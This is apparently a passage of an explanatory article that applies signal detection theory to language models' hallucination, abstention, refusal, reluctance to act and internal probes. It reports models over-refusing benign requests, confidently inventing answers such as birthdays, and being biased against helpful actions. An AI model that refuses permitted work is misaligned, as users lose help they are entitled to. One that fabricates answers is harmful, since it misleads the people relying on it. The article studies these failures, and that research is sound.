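|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If mistakes aren't penalized, a model should answer every question, however poor its chances. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have put their models in this situation. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains made-up facts. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits what it doesn't know.

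Kalai and colleagues give a separate reason, related to sensitivity, why models make such errors. They consider a yes/no task in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors, and the model labels as valid any statement with a probability above a fixed threshold. They prove that a base model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate on this task, if its probabilities are roughly calibrated and plausible errors far outnumber valid statements. For example, a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

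This explains why a model lacks the right date but not why it gives a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The model may have had no usable sign that it was guessing, or it may have had one but answered anyway because training had rewarded guesses. Counting its false answers cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

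The argument about scoring is also about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training models under different scoring rules. A developer could train a model to abstain and accept a lower ranking, but Kalai and colleagues argue that few will while abstaining lowers scores on the best-known benchmarks.

They propose that benchmarks state the penalty in the instructions, as some school exams do. For a threshold of t, the penalty would be t/(1 − t), which is the rule above rearranged. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Repeating the test at several thresholds would show whether the model abstains more as the penalty for errors rises, and would give several points on the second-order ROC curve.

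Small models may not respond consistently to such instructions. In Cacioli's March experiment, prompts that called for bolder or more cautious answers did not shift the criterion gradually. Under the cautious prompt, the instruction-trained version of Llama declined 10.6% of the questions and Mistral declined 8.0%, and their confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5's reaction to risk suggests that larger models might do better, and Servajean and Servajean suggest stating different levels of risk in a test that allows abstention.

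An outside program can also do the abstaining, by withholding every answer whose probability is too low. The July revision reports what happens if it withholds the less confident half. Accuracy on the remaining TriviaQA answers rises from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama's instruction-trained version and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a fourth model that the revision includes. Under the scoring rule above, those figures give these points per 100 questions:

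| λ | Llama, answers all | Llama, answers half | Gemma, answers all | Gemma, answers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 41 | 63 | 40 |
| 1 | 17 | 33 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | −66 | 16 | −49 | 10 |

If mistakes carry no penalty, Gemma scores higher because it gets more answers right. If each mistake loses a point, both models do better by answering only half the questions, and Llama overtakes Gemma because its confidence is a better guide to which half to answer. A ranking by accuracy would not show Llama's advantage. Its lead is small enough that the remaining scoring errors could affect it, and half may not be the best share for either model to answer.

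Penalties also increase the effect of those scoring errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer may not match the accepted list because the list is incomplete. With a λ of 3, a right answer that the program marks wrong leaves the model's score four points lower than it should be, and a developer who trained a model on such scores would teach it to withhold some correct answers.

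Another way to decide when to abstain is to ask the same question several times and withhold the answer if the replies differ. This would have caught the three birthdays. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, it misses errors that a model makes consistently, and models do repeat common human misconceptions. A model that gives the same false answer every time is as consistent as one repeating a fact, so no criterion based on consistency can separate the two.

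## Do refusals reflect discrimination or readiness to refuse?

A model abstains because it is unsure of the answer, and it refuses because the request seems harmful. Refusal fits the yes/no task directly, with an unsafe request as the signal, a safe request as noise, and a refusal as a "yes". Refusing an unsafe request is a hit and answering one is a miss. Refusing a safe request is a false alarm, which safety researchers call over-refusal. A high d' means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones well, and a low c means it refuses readily.

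Some safety tests, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests. Like the memory test in which every face was old, they measure only the hit rate, so a program that refused everything would get a perfect score.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on requests about protein design. Seven models, including Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, always refused a set of 15 requests that any safe model should refuse, so the hit rate doesn't distinguish these two. The main set had 141 research requests, a third of them benign, a third borderline and a third "dual-use", meaning that they involved dangerous pathogens or toxins. Kimi refused about 95% of the main set, so it must have refused more than 80% of the benign requests. Grok's refusal rate was 79 percentage points higher for dual-use requests than for benign ones, the widest gap of any model, so it can't have refused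 more than about 21% of the benign requests.

This gap is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it has the weakness described earlier of changing with the criterion. The gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% smaller than for earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use requests. If the earlier versions already refused nearly all dual-use requests, a lower criterion could have shrunk the gap without loss of discrimination. These requests also had a legitimate research purpose, so a model that answers them may use a different standard from the benchmark's for what is acceptable.

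To measure false alarms, researchers have built sets of safe requests that sound unsafe. XSTest has 250 of these, written by hand, and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. According to Weidener and colleagues, its makers found that safer models also tended to refuse more safe requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models. One of those models, Airavata, refused 40.7% of safe requests but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. If it refused all the other harmful requests, its d' was about 1.4. A model that refused the same share of harmful requests but only 4% of safe ones would have a d' of 2.9.

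The formulas for the two rates help explain how both findings could be true. Since z(H) is d'/2 − c and z(F) is −d'/2 − c, across any group of models:

covariance of z(H) and z(F) = variance of c − ¼ × variance of d'

If models differ mainly in their criteria, the two refusal rates rise and fall together, whereas if they differ mainly in sensitivity, models with higher hit rates have fewer false alarms. The two effects cancel when the standard deviation of d' is twice that of c. A correlation near zero therefore suggests that the 21 models differed substantially in both, though with so few models the true correlation could easily be 0.4 or −0.4.

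### System prompts and the refusal criterion

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured both rates while they varied the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's request. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, with priorities such as refusing harmful requests, answering directly, clarifying the user's intent, and offering safe help. Each kind had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts. A vague "refuse" prompt told the model to be "safety-first", an explicit one described what to refuse, and the third level added instructions for doubtful cases.

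Ten open models answered 850 requests under every prompt, 600 of them unsafe and 250 safe. Three leading commercial models answered far fewer. The table gives partial η² (eta squared), the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors' contributions have been set aside:

| Factor | Effect on c | Effect on d' |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.286 | 0.080 |
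| Clarity of system prompt | 0.188 | 0.014 |

All 13 models had a lower c under "refuse" prompts than under "answer" prompts, with means of 0.302 and 0.553. Clearer prompts also made models readier to refuse. The mean c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with the third level, while d' hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

For a model with a d' of 2.4, the difference between "refuse" and "answer" prompts would look like this:

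| Prompt | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" | 0.302 | 82% | 7% |
| "Answer" | 0.553 | 74% | 4% |

A developer who looked only at the unsafe requests would think that the "refuse" prompt had made the model better at spotting harm. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. If they made up 1% of 10,000 requests, switching from the "answer" prompt to the "refuse" prompt would refuse about seven more unsafe requests and about 265 more safe ones. By the formula for the best criterion, the "answer" prompt's criterion would be best if answering an unsafe request were 26 times as bad as refusing a safe one, and the "refuse" prompt's would be best if it were 48 times as bad.

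Even an irrelevant blank image can also move the criterion. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that it did so in 17 of 22 model settings, making some stricter and others more lenient.

A prompt about safety could shift c by raising the model's estimate of how harmful every request is, so a shift in c does not show that only the model's threshold for refusing changed. The same is true of the risk warnings given to GPT-5.

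Other interventions seem to improve discrimination. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), an older model, Llama-2-7B-chat, complied with 86% of XSTest's safe requests when it answered directly and 94% when prompted to reflect first. The paper reports no loss of safety. If the hit rate stayed the same, cutting false alarms from 14% to 6% raises d' by about 0.5. Gupta and Tanwisuth mostly used prompts to tell models what to prioritise. They also turned reasoning off in the Qwen model that has a reasoning mode and ran the commercial models on low effort, so their result may not extend to prompts that make a model think for longer.

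Changing the training data can have a larger effect. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that one such change cut refusals of acceptable requests near the boundary by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in another, while refusals of requests the models should refuse fell by only 3 and 4 points. A criterion shift alone could explain the first model's result only if that model had initially refused about 99.9% of the requests it should refuse, so better discrimination is the more likely explanation. Results on XSTest and on general harmfulness changed little, so the improvement was local.

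### What counts as a refusal

Gupta and Tanwisuth's main comparison is fairly robust. In the ten models that saw all 850 requests, the kind of prompt again affected c (0.360) much more than d' (0.063), and the same was true of all 13 models on the 28 requests they shared. The scores of individual commercial models are much less reliable. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests used in this analysis. Only eight of the 28 shared requests were unsafe, so each of those eight counts for 12.5 percentage points of the hit rate. Gemini's d' of 4.08, against 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude, could easily change with a different small set of requests.

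Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest scores, 1.18 and 0.98. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, so their 512-token output limit may have cut off some responses before the model reached a decision. If so, the scores understate how well these models discriminate.

A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did most of the labelling. It received only the response, without the request or the system prompt, and sorted it into one of six categories, including refusal, compliance, clarification and safe help. It labelled each response three times with different instructions, and disagreements went to a panel of judges. One person labelled 105 responses from the commercial models and agreed with the automated label on 69% of them. The automated labels matched on 18 of the 21 responses that the person labelled as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe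 help, such as declining part of a request and offering an alternative. The automated system labelled six of the other 22 as refusals.

The calculation of d' and c counted everything except an outright refusal as a "no". A model that responds to an unsafe request with a question, or declines the dangerous part and helps with the rest, therefore scores a miss, as if it had given full instructions. This can lower d' as well as raise c. For example, the model above refuses 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones. If a new prompt turned a quarter of each kind of refusal into clarifying questions, the refusal rates would fall to 61% and 5%, d' would fall from 2.4 to 1.9, and c would rise from 0.3 to 0.7. Yet the model may be no worse at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

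Something like this may explain part of the small effect on d' in the experiment. Prompts that prioritized clarifying raised the share of clarifying responses from 32% to 47%, and their mean d' was 2.28, compared with 2.46 for "answer" prompts. Unequal spreads could also have contributed.

Weidener and colleagues found that half of 18 leading models often hedged but still helped with dual-use requests. If every response must be classified as either a refusal or compliance, the category chosen for these partial answers can change which model looks better.

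### A decision with computed evidence

Every refusal benchmark also depends on people, or on models that imitate their judgments, to decide which requests are unsafe. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead studied a decision whose right answer follows from a rule. Their test, FlipAct, describes a physical situation and a tool, and the model must judge whether using the tool would be wise. "Yes" means acting, so a high criterion means reluctance to act, whereas in the refusal tests it meant reluctance to refuse.

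The state of an object is a whole number, with 0 as normal. A room might be at −2 (very dry) or +3 (dangerously wet). Each tool moves the state by one to three steps in one direction. The evidence for using it is the reduction in distance from normal:

evidence = distance from 0 before − distance from 0 after

The right answer is "yes" if the evidence is above zero. A humidifier that adds two steps and an industrial dehumidifier that removes three give four questions:

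| | Very dry room (−2) | Dangerously wet room (+3) |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier | ends at 0, evidence +2: yes | ends at +5, evidence −2: no |
| Industrial dehumidifier | ends at −5, evidence −3: no | ends at 0, evidence +3: yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do. A model that always approves of humidifiers will get one of the two humidifier questions wrong.

Language models supplied the tools' properties, and no person checked each one. A model from another family repeated a sample of this work and agreed exactly on the size of a tool's effect only two-thirds of the time, though the two answers never differed by more than one step. Dong and colleagues therefore deliberately added errors of this kind. The ranking of the tested models barely changed, and the errors made those models look more willing to act, so they can't explain the reluctance described below.

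For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each level of evidence E:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion τ (tau) is the level of evidence at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. A model that followed the rule without bias would have a τ near zero, and a positive τ means the model answers "yes" too rarely.

They tested 44 open models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 0.58 in the 32-billion version. Sensitivity also predicted d' on three of four other tests of when to act, with correlations of about 0.7. Of the 21 models for which the data gave a clear estimate of the criterion, 18 were biased against acting. The median "yes" rate was 47% for helpful actions and 15% for harmful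 ones. A model with both of those rates would have a d' of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.6.

A model's size did not determine its criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small with the same 24 billion parameters had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10. A model's criterion on FlipAct also did not consistently predict its criterion on the other tests, so a model that is reluctant to recommend a dehumidifier isn't necessarily reluctant to call a software tool. The correlation was close to zero on three of those tests, and on the fourth it depended on three unusual models.

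The computed scale was less useful than it might have been, because the models responded to the direction of the evidence but hardly at all to its size. They were no more likely to say "yes" at +3 than at +1. They also said "yes" to tools that overshot, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot, about as often as to tools that helped. In nine of the 21 models, the "yes" rate never reached 50% at any level of evidence, so τ comes from extending the fitted curve. τ is also nearly proportional to c divided by d', so a less sensitive model has a more extreme τ at the same c. Dong and colleagues rely only on the sign of τ and its ranking of the models.

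### Reluctance to act or a preference for "No"

A model could get a high τ because it demands strong evidence before recommending a tool, or because it tends to answer "No" to any question. Dong and colleagues separated the two in much the same way as Linares and colleagues did for tilted patches. They asked the same questions in reverse, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" now meant acting. Reluctance to act raises the criterion under both wordings. A preference for "No" raises it under the normal wording and lowers it under the reversed one. The average of the two criteria therefore measures the reluctance (t), and half their difference measures the preference (b). In these three models, the reversed figure is the average over three reversed wordings:

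| Model | τ, normal | τ, reversed | Reluctance to act (t) | Preference for "No" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.50 | 3.10 | 2.80 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.62 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | 3.42 |

The three models look equally cautious under the normal wording. Gemma is reluctant to act under either wording. GLM mostly answers "No" under both, so its apparent caution disappears when "No" means going ahead. Of the 16 models tested this way, GLM and three versions of Qwen3.5 had a high criterion because they favored the word "No", and the other 12 remained reluctant to act after the correction for that preference. Some of the estimates from the reversed wordings are rough, because the models answered those wordings less consistently and several values lie outside the evidence range of −3 to +3. The method also assumes that the preference for "No" is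 equally strong under both wordings.

Refusals have no single answer word to reverse, but they could reflect a similar habit. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this is more consistent with the models using a few stock templates than with reasoning about each case.

### Steering the criterion

Dong and colleagues also tried to move the criterion by changing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer "Yes" or "No" on FlipAct. They trained the probe only on the model's own answers, whether or not they were right. This gave them a direction in activation space that pointed towards "Yes". They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model worked on another test,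 a technique called steering.

On 600 questions about whether to call a software tool, steering moved the criterion towards acting in all five models in the main comparison. Mistral-Small's share of calls rose from 37% to 55%, and its c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. The effect was much smaller in some of the others, and one of the five showed no reliable shift when the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the questions and measured the shift on the rest. They considered only strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, so d' stayed fairly stable partly because of how they chose the strength.

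Their follow-up gives better evidence that the criterion can move alone. They trained each of four models to imitate a steered copy of itself, so that the change would persist without steering, and tested them on new FlipAct questions. The criterion fell in all four, though in one the drop was just short of statistical significance. In Qwen3-8B, τ went from 2.33 to −2.11. No model's slope changed significantly, but for two the data were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful change. The AUC on five other tests is more informative. Dong and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities the models gave each answer, without using a criterion, and it never changed by more than about 0.01.

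In one of these tests, d' would have been misleading. Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72, which looks like a large gain in sensitivity, but its AUC fell slightly. The slope of its z-ROC was 1.42, and when the slope is above 1, the calculated d' rises as the criterion becomes more lenient.

Reversed wordings showed that much of the shift was a preference for "Yes". After training, Qwen3-8B favoured acting 30 percentage points more often under the normal wording but 11 points less often under the reversed ones. Greater readiness to act should have raised both figures. About 9 points of the change were common to both wordings, and the other 20 or so changed direction when the wording was reversed. Two tests where "Yes" wasn't an available answer gave some sign of a broader change. In those tests, the criteria of two models moved slightly further (by less than 0.1) than those of copies trained only to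 favour "Yes".

Training on the correct answers did raise sensitivity. It increased accuracy on new FlipAct questions by 17 to 24 points and brought τ close to zero. The gain did not transfer reliably to other tests, so the models may have learned how FlipAct's tools and rules work without becoming generally better at deciding when to act.

### Recognising harm and refusing

In an experiment on hearing, the same tone produces different evidence on different trials. But a language model running at a temperature of zero, as several did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, should normally give the same response to the same request, so the spread that d' relies on comes mostly from differences between requests. The same model would have a high d' on a benchmark of blunt threats and innocent questions, and a lower d' on one with many borderline cases. Gupta and Tanwisuth's estimates did change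 with the set of requests.

A miss also does not necessarily mean that the model failed to recognise harm. Suppose a model identifies every unsafe request correctly, but its developers have trained it to answer one category that makes up a fifth of the unsafe requests in the test. It refuses the other 80% and, by mistake, 2% of the safe requests. Its d' is 2.9. A model with no such policy would have the same d' if it refused at the same rates because it found some unsafe requests hard to spot. More refusal data of the same kind would not distinguish the two models unless someone noticed that the first model's misses all belonged to one category. Gupta and Tanwisuth accept that their d' describes how refusals separate the two kinds of request and does not directly measure a model's ability to recognise harm. Measuring that ability requires other evidence, such as the model's internal states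 or its answers to a different question.

Some of the discrimination may take place outside the model. Every refusal recorded for Anthropic's models on RefusalBench's 15 should-refuse requests came from a content filter in the surrounding service. Their hit rate therefore describes the service as a whole, though a customer may not care which component refused.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested whether four models could predict their own refusals. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The signal here is the model's later refusal, whether or not the request is harmful, and a "yes" is a predicted refusal. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics at five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each also appeared in two paraphrases.

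| Model | d' | c | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama discriminated better than GPT-5.2 but made more mistakes, because it predicted refusals too readily. Its predictions were correct for 99% of the requests it nearly always refused but only 69% of those it nearly always answered.

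All four models predicted less well near the boundary. GPT-5.2's d' was 1.78 for requests it refused at most 20% of the time and 0.51 for those it refused 20% to 40% of the time. This drop doesn't necessarily reflect poor self-knowledge, because if a model refuses a request only some of the time, partly by chance, no prediction made beforehand can be right every time.

High scores on clear cases don't prove self-knowledge either. A model could predict its refusals from how harmful a request sounds, as an outsider could. Comparing its predictions with a different model's predictions of the same refusals would help to show whether it has information about itself that the other model lacks.

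These results also depended heavily on the definition of refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals. Counting only full refusals changed accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models but by 0.3 points for Llama, which then overtook GPT-5.2, 80% to 57%.

The prediction errors are the most relevant to what refusals express. They were most common on requests that Gondil had classed as "likely harmful", 57% of which the models refused. In most of these errors, the model predicted a refusal but did not refuse. Across all requests, Claude Sonnet 4 made this mistake 60 times and the opposite one three times. Gondil suggests that the models recognised the requests as harmful but needed stronger evidence to refuse than to predict a refusal. If so, a d' calculated from their refusals would understate how well they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But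 the prediction prompt also asked for a rating of harm, which may have made the requests seem more dangerous than they did when the models only had to respond.

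## Do a model's answers use what it represents?

Gondil suggests that models recognise some requests as harmful and answer them anyway. This is hard to check from the answers alone, but a language model is a computer program, so a researcher can record every number it computes, change some of them and run the same trial again.

### Recording and changing internal states

A model splits a prompt into tokens and processes them in several dozen layers. In each layer, it computes an internal state for every token, which is a long list of numbers. A token's state can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, and the answer comes from the state at the last token. If a prompt contains a text followed by a question about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the tokens after the text.

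Researchers can read these states with a probe, like the one Dong and colleagues used, trained on some labelled examples and tested on others. They can also change the states by steering or by activation patching. In activation patching, they run one model on a prompt, copy its states at chosen tokens in one layer, and put them into a second model running on the same prompt. If the second model's answers become like the first model's, the copied states carried the difference between the two.

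The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model helps describe what such experiments find. A judge has only cues to the truth, such as the size and brightness of a spot on a scan, and can fail because the cues are uninformative or because the judge uses informative cues badly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) divides the judge's part into two steps, encoding and readout. A model encodes the cues in its internal states, then uses those states to produce an answer. The radiologist in an earlier example, who saw a spot's brightness but ignored it, failed at readout. A probe tests only encoding, while the d' of the answers depends on both steps.

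### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock asked which step changes during post-training, the training that turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant. Six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study and never published them, so no model could have memorised them.

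AI texts were the signal. The evidence variable was the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the answer "AI" minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to "human". Laubrock calculated the AUC from these values and converted it with d' = √2 × z(AUC), which is the earlier formula for the AUC rearranged. The table shows d' for the probes (the median across models) and for the answers before and after post-training, with the same prompt:

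| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
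| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

The probes separated the texts far better than the answers did. Post-training lowered the answers' d' in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average fall across three versions of the prompt was 0.29, but d' fell with all three in only eight of the 18 comparisons. The decline is a tendency across models and prompts, and any single cell of the table could change if the prompt were worded differently.

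Many of the values are negative. After post-training, Qwen3's d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments corresponds to an AUC of 0.24, so a randomly chosen AI text would get a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text only 24% of the time. The choice of criterion can't cause this, because moving the criterion doesn't change the order of the texts. Laubrock's d' comes from the ranking of all the texts, so it avoids a problem with using a single hit rate, which can fall below its false-alarm rate at an extreme criterion if the spreads are unequal, even when the evidence is good overall.

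The models seem to have used misleading cues. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages in this collection were less formal than that. Laubrock suggests that this could be an outdated stereotype based on earlier assistants' writing. Cues also differ between kinds of text. Probes that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments had a median d' of about −0.5 when applied to the chats in the two Gemma models. A negative d' therefore need not mean that a model holds a correct judgment and reverses it, because one fixed rule can work on news and fail on chats.

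Laubrock also tested whether the criterion in these judgments can shift without a change in sensitivity, as the theory predicts. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts were by AI and others that 80% were. In the 14 comparisons where the answers weren't nearly all the same, the criterion moved every time and d' changed reliably in three. When the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer who believed it would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text, because the prior odds go from 1/4 to 4. The base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40, much like people who shift their criterion too little. Five of the six post-trained models raised them too much, by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds to everything.

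### Where post-training acts

Laubrock traced the change in two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, to supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. On the textbook summaries, Apertus's d' fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after fine-tuning. To find where in the prompt the change lay, Laubrock patched the base model's states into the fine-tuned model at layer 16 of 32. Patching the states for the text itself made almost no difference (d' was −0.11), but patching those for the question after the text restored d' to 0.41.

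This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model draws on the text when it processes the question. That is only part of the explanation, because in the lower layers of Apertus the text states carried between a fifth and two-thirds of the difference. Combining two models also has effects of its own. Replacing the base model's question states with the fine-tuned model's lowered its d' to −0.42, well below that of either model alone. Patching shows which states can transfer a difference, but researchers need more evidence to say where the model computes it.

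Laubrock's texts are confidential or under copyright, so nobody else can repeat the authorship experiment exactly. A second experiment used public data and had the opposite result. The models judged 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. Probes on the base models separated true from false perfectly, giving the highest d' that this number of pairs allows, 4.54. The answers of several base models were much worse, and post-training repaired them:

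| | d' of answers, base model | d' of answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The two Gemma base models rarely gave either of the requested answers, so their figures are less reliable. Reversing every answer from the Apertus base model would have given it a d' of 0.88, still far below the probe's.

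A probe that Laubrock trained on ordinary statements put true and false negated statements in the wrong order in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models (−1.28 and −1.43), and in the right order after fine-tuning (0.69 and 3.05). The base models may have judged whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the word "not". In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states for the statement alone into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement, so much of the improvement came from how the model encoded the statement. Describing post-training as a change in readout therefore fits this result less well than it fits the authorship results.

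### What the labels teach

The training data might explain why post-training helped one judgment and harmed the other. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. A search for phrases can miss examples, so Laubrock also ran an experiment. Copies of the OLMo 2 base model trained on the same 20,000 conversations, and most of them also on 1,994 short judgments of German news articles. In one condition the labels were correct. In another they followed a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI, in a third they were random, and in a fourth the question was about the article's topic. The table gives the d' of the authorship answers afterwards:

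| Texts judged | Correct labels | Stereotype | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on about 2,000 correct labels made the models' answers good on news and textbooks but worse than chance on the chats. Probes on the chats did about as well after training (1.32) as in the base model (1.42). Laubrock then applied a probe for AI-written news, taken from the base model, to the 300 chats. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Classifiers that only counted words or letter sequences in the news predicted the answers less well (0.32 and 0.43). Training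 seems to have taught the models to answer from a signal for AI-written news that was already in their internal states, even when that signal didn't suit the text.

The experiment shows that labels can set the direction of a readout. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline in d' from the original post-training, so the experiment does not explain that decline.

### A threshold in the wrong place

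Other researchers think most gaps between probes and answers have a simpler cause. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe on its internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

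Villuri and colleagues then looked at the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" just before it answered. The difference between the two scores tended to favor "yes" more for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89, but it was always on the "yes" side of the threshold, on average 4.6 standard deviations away. Moving the threshold by an amount chosen using other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The scores had a d' of 1.72, and signal detection theory predicts that an observer with that d' and a neutral criterion will be right Φ(0.86), or 80.5%, of the time.

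In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the output scores. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most "hidden knowledge" of this kind is visible in the output scores to anyone who ignores the threshold. They distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information:

| | AUC of probe | AUC of output scores | Does moving the threshold help? |
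|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | yes |
| Concealed | high | about 0.5 | no |
| Undetected | low | low | no |

Laubrock's inverted answers don't fit any of these rows, since the AUC of their output scores is well below 0.5. Villuri and colleagues also found inverted answers when they asked for arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no". With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 0.03, and moving the threshold left its accuracy at about 50%. They think the model had reached the right verdict but attached it to the wrong letter.

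A badly placed criterion explains part of Laubrock's data. In 23 of the 36 conditions with the standard prompt, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. In a pilot study, four commercial models each labeled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI, even though two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written those messages. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, so its main fault was an extreme criterion. GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest of the four, had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which changing the criterion could not fix.

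Some models had both low sensitivity and a strong response bias. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models called nearly every negated statement false. If we assume equal spreads, their accuracies with a neutral criterion would have been about 66% and 33%, respectively. After fine-tuning, OLMo 2 had a d' of 3.36, which corresponds to about 95% accuracy with a neutral criterion.

Worked examples in the prompt also had different effects in the two studies. Four examples centred Qwen3-0.6B's scores on the threshold but barely changed their AUC, from 0.88 to 0.89. In Laubrock's experiment, 16 examples reliably raised d' in eight of 11 cases on the chats, so they changed the ranking of the texts. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had the threshold fault, so post-training did not cause it.

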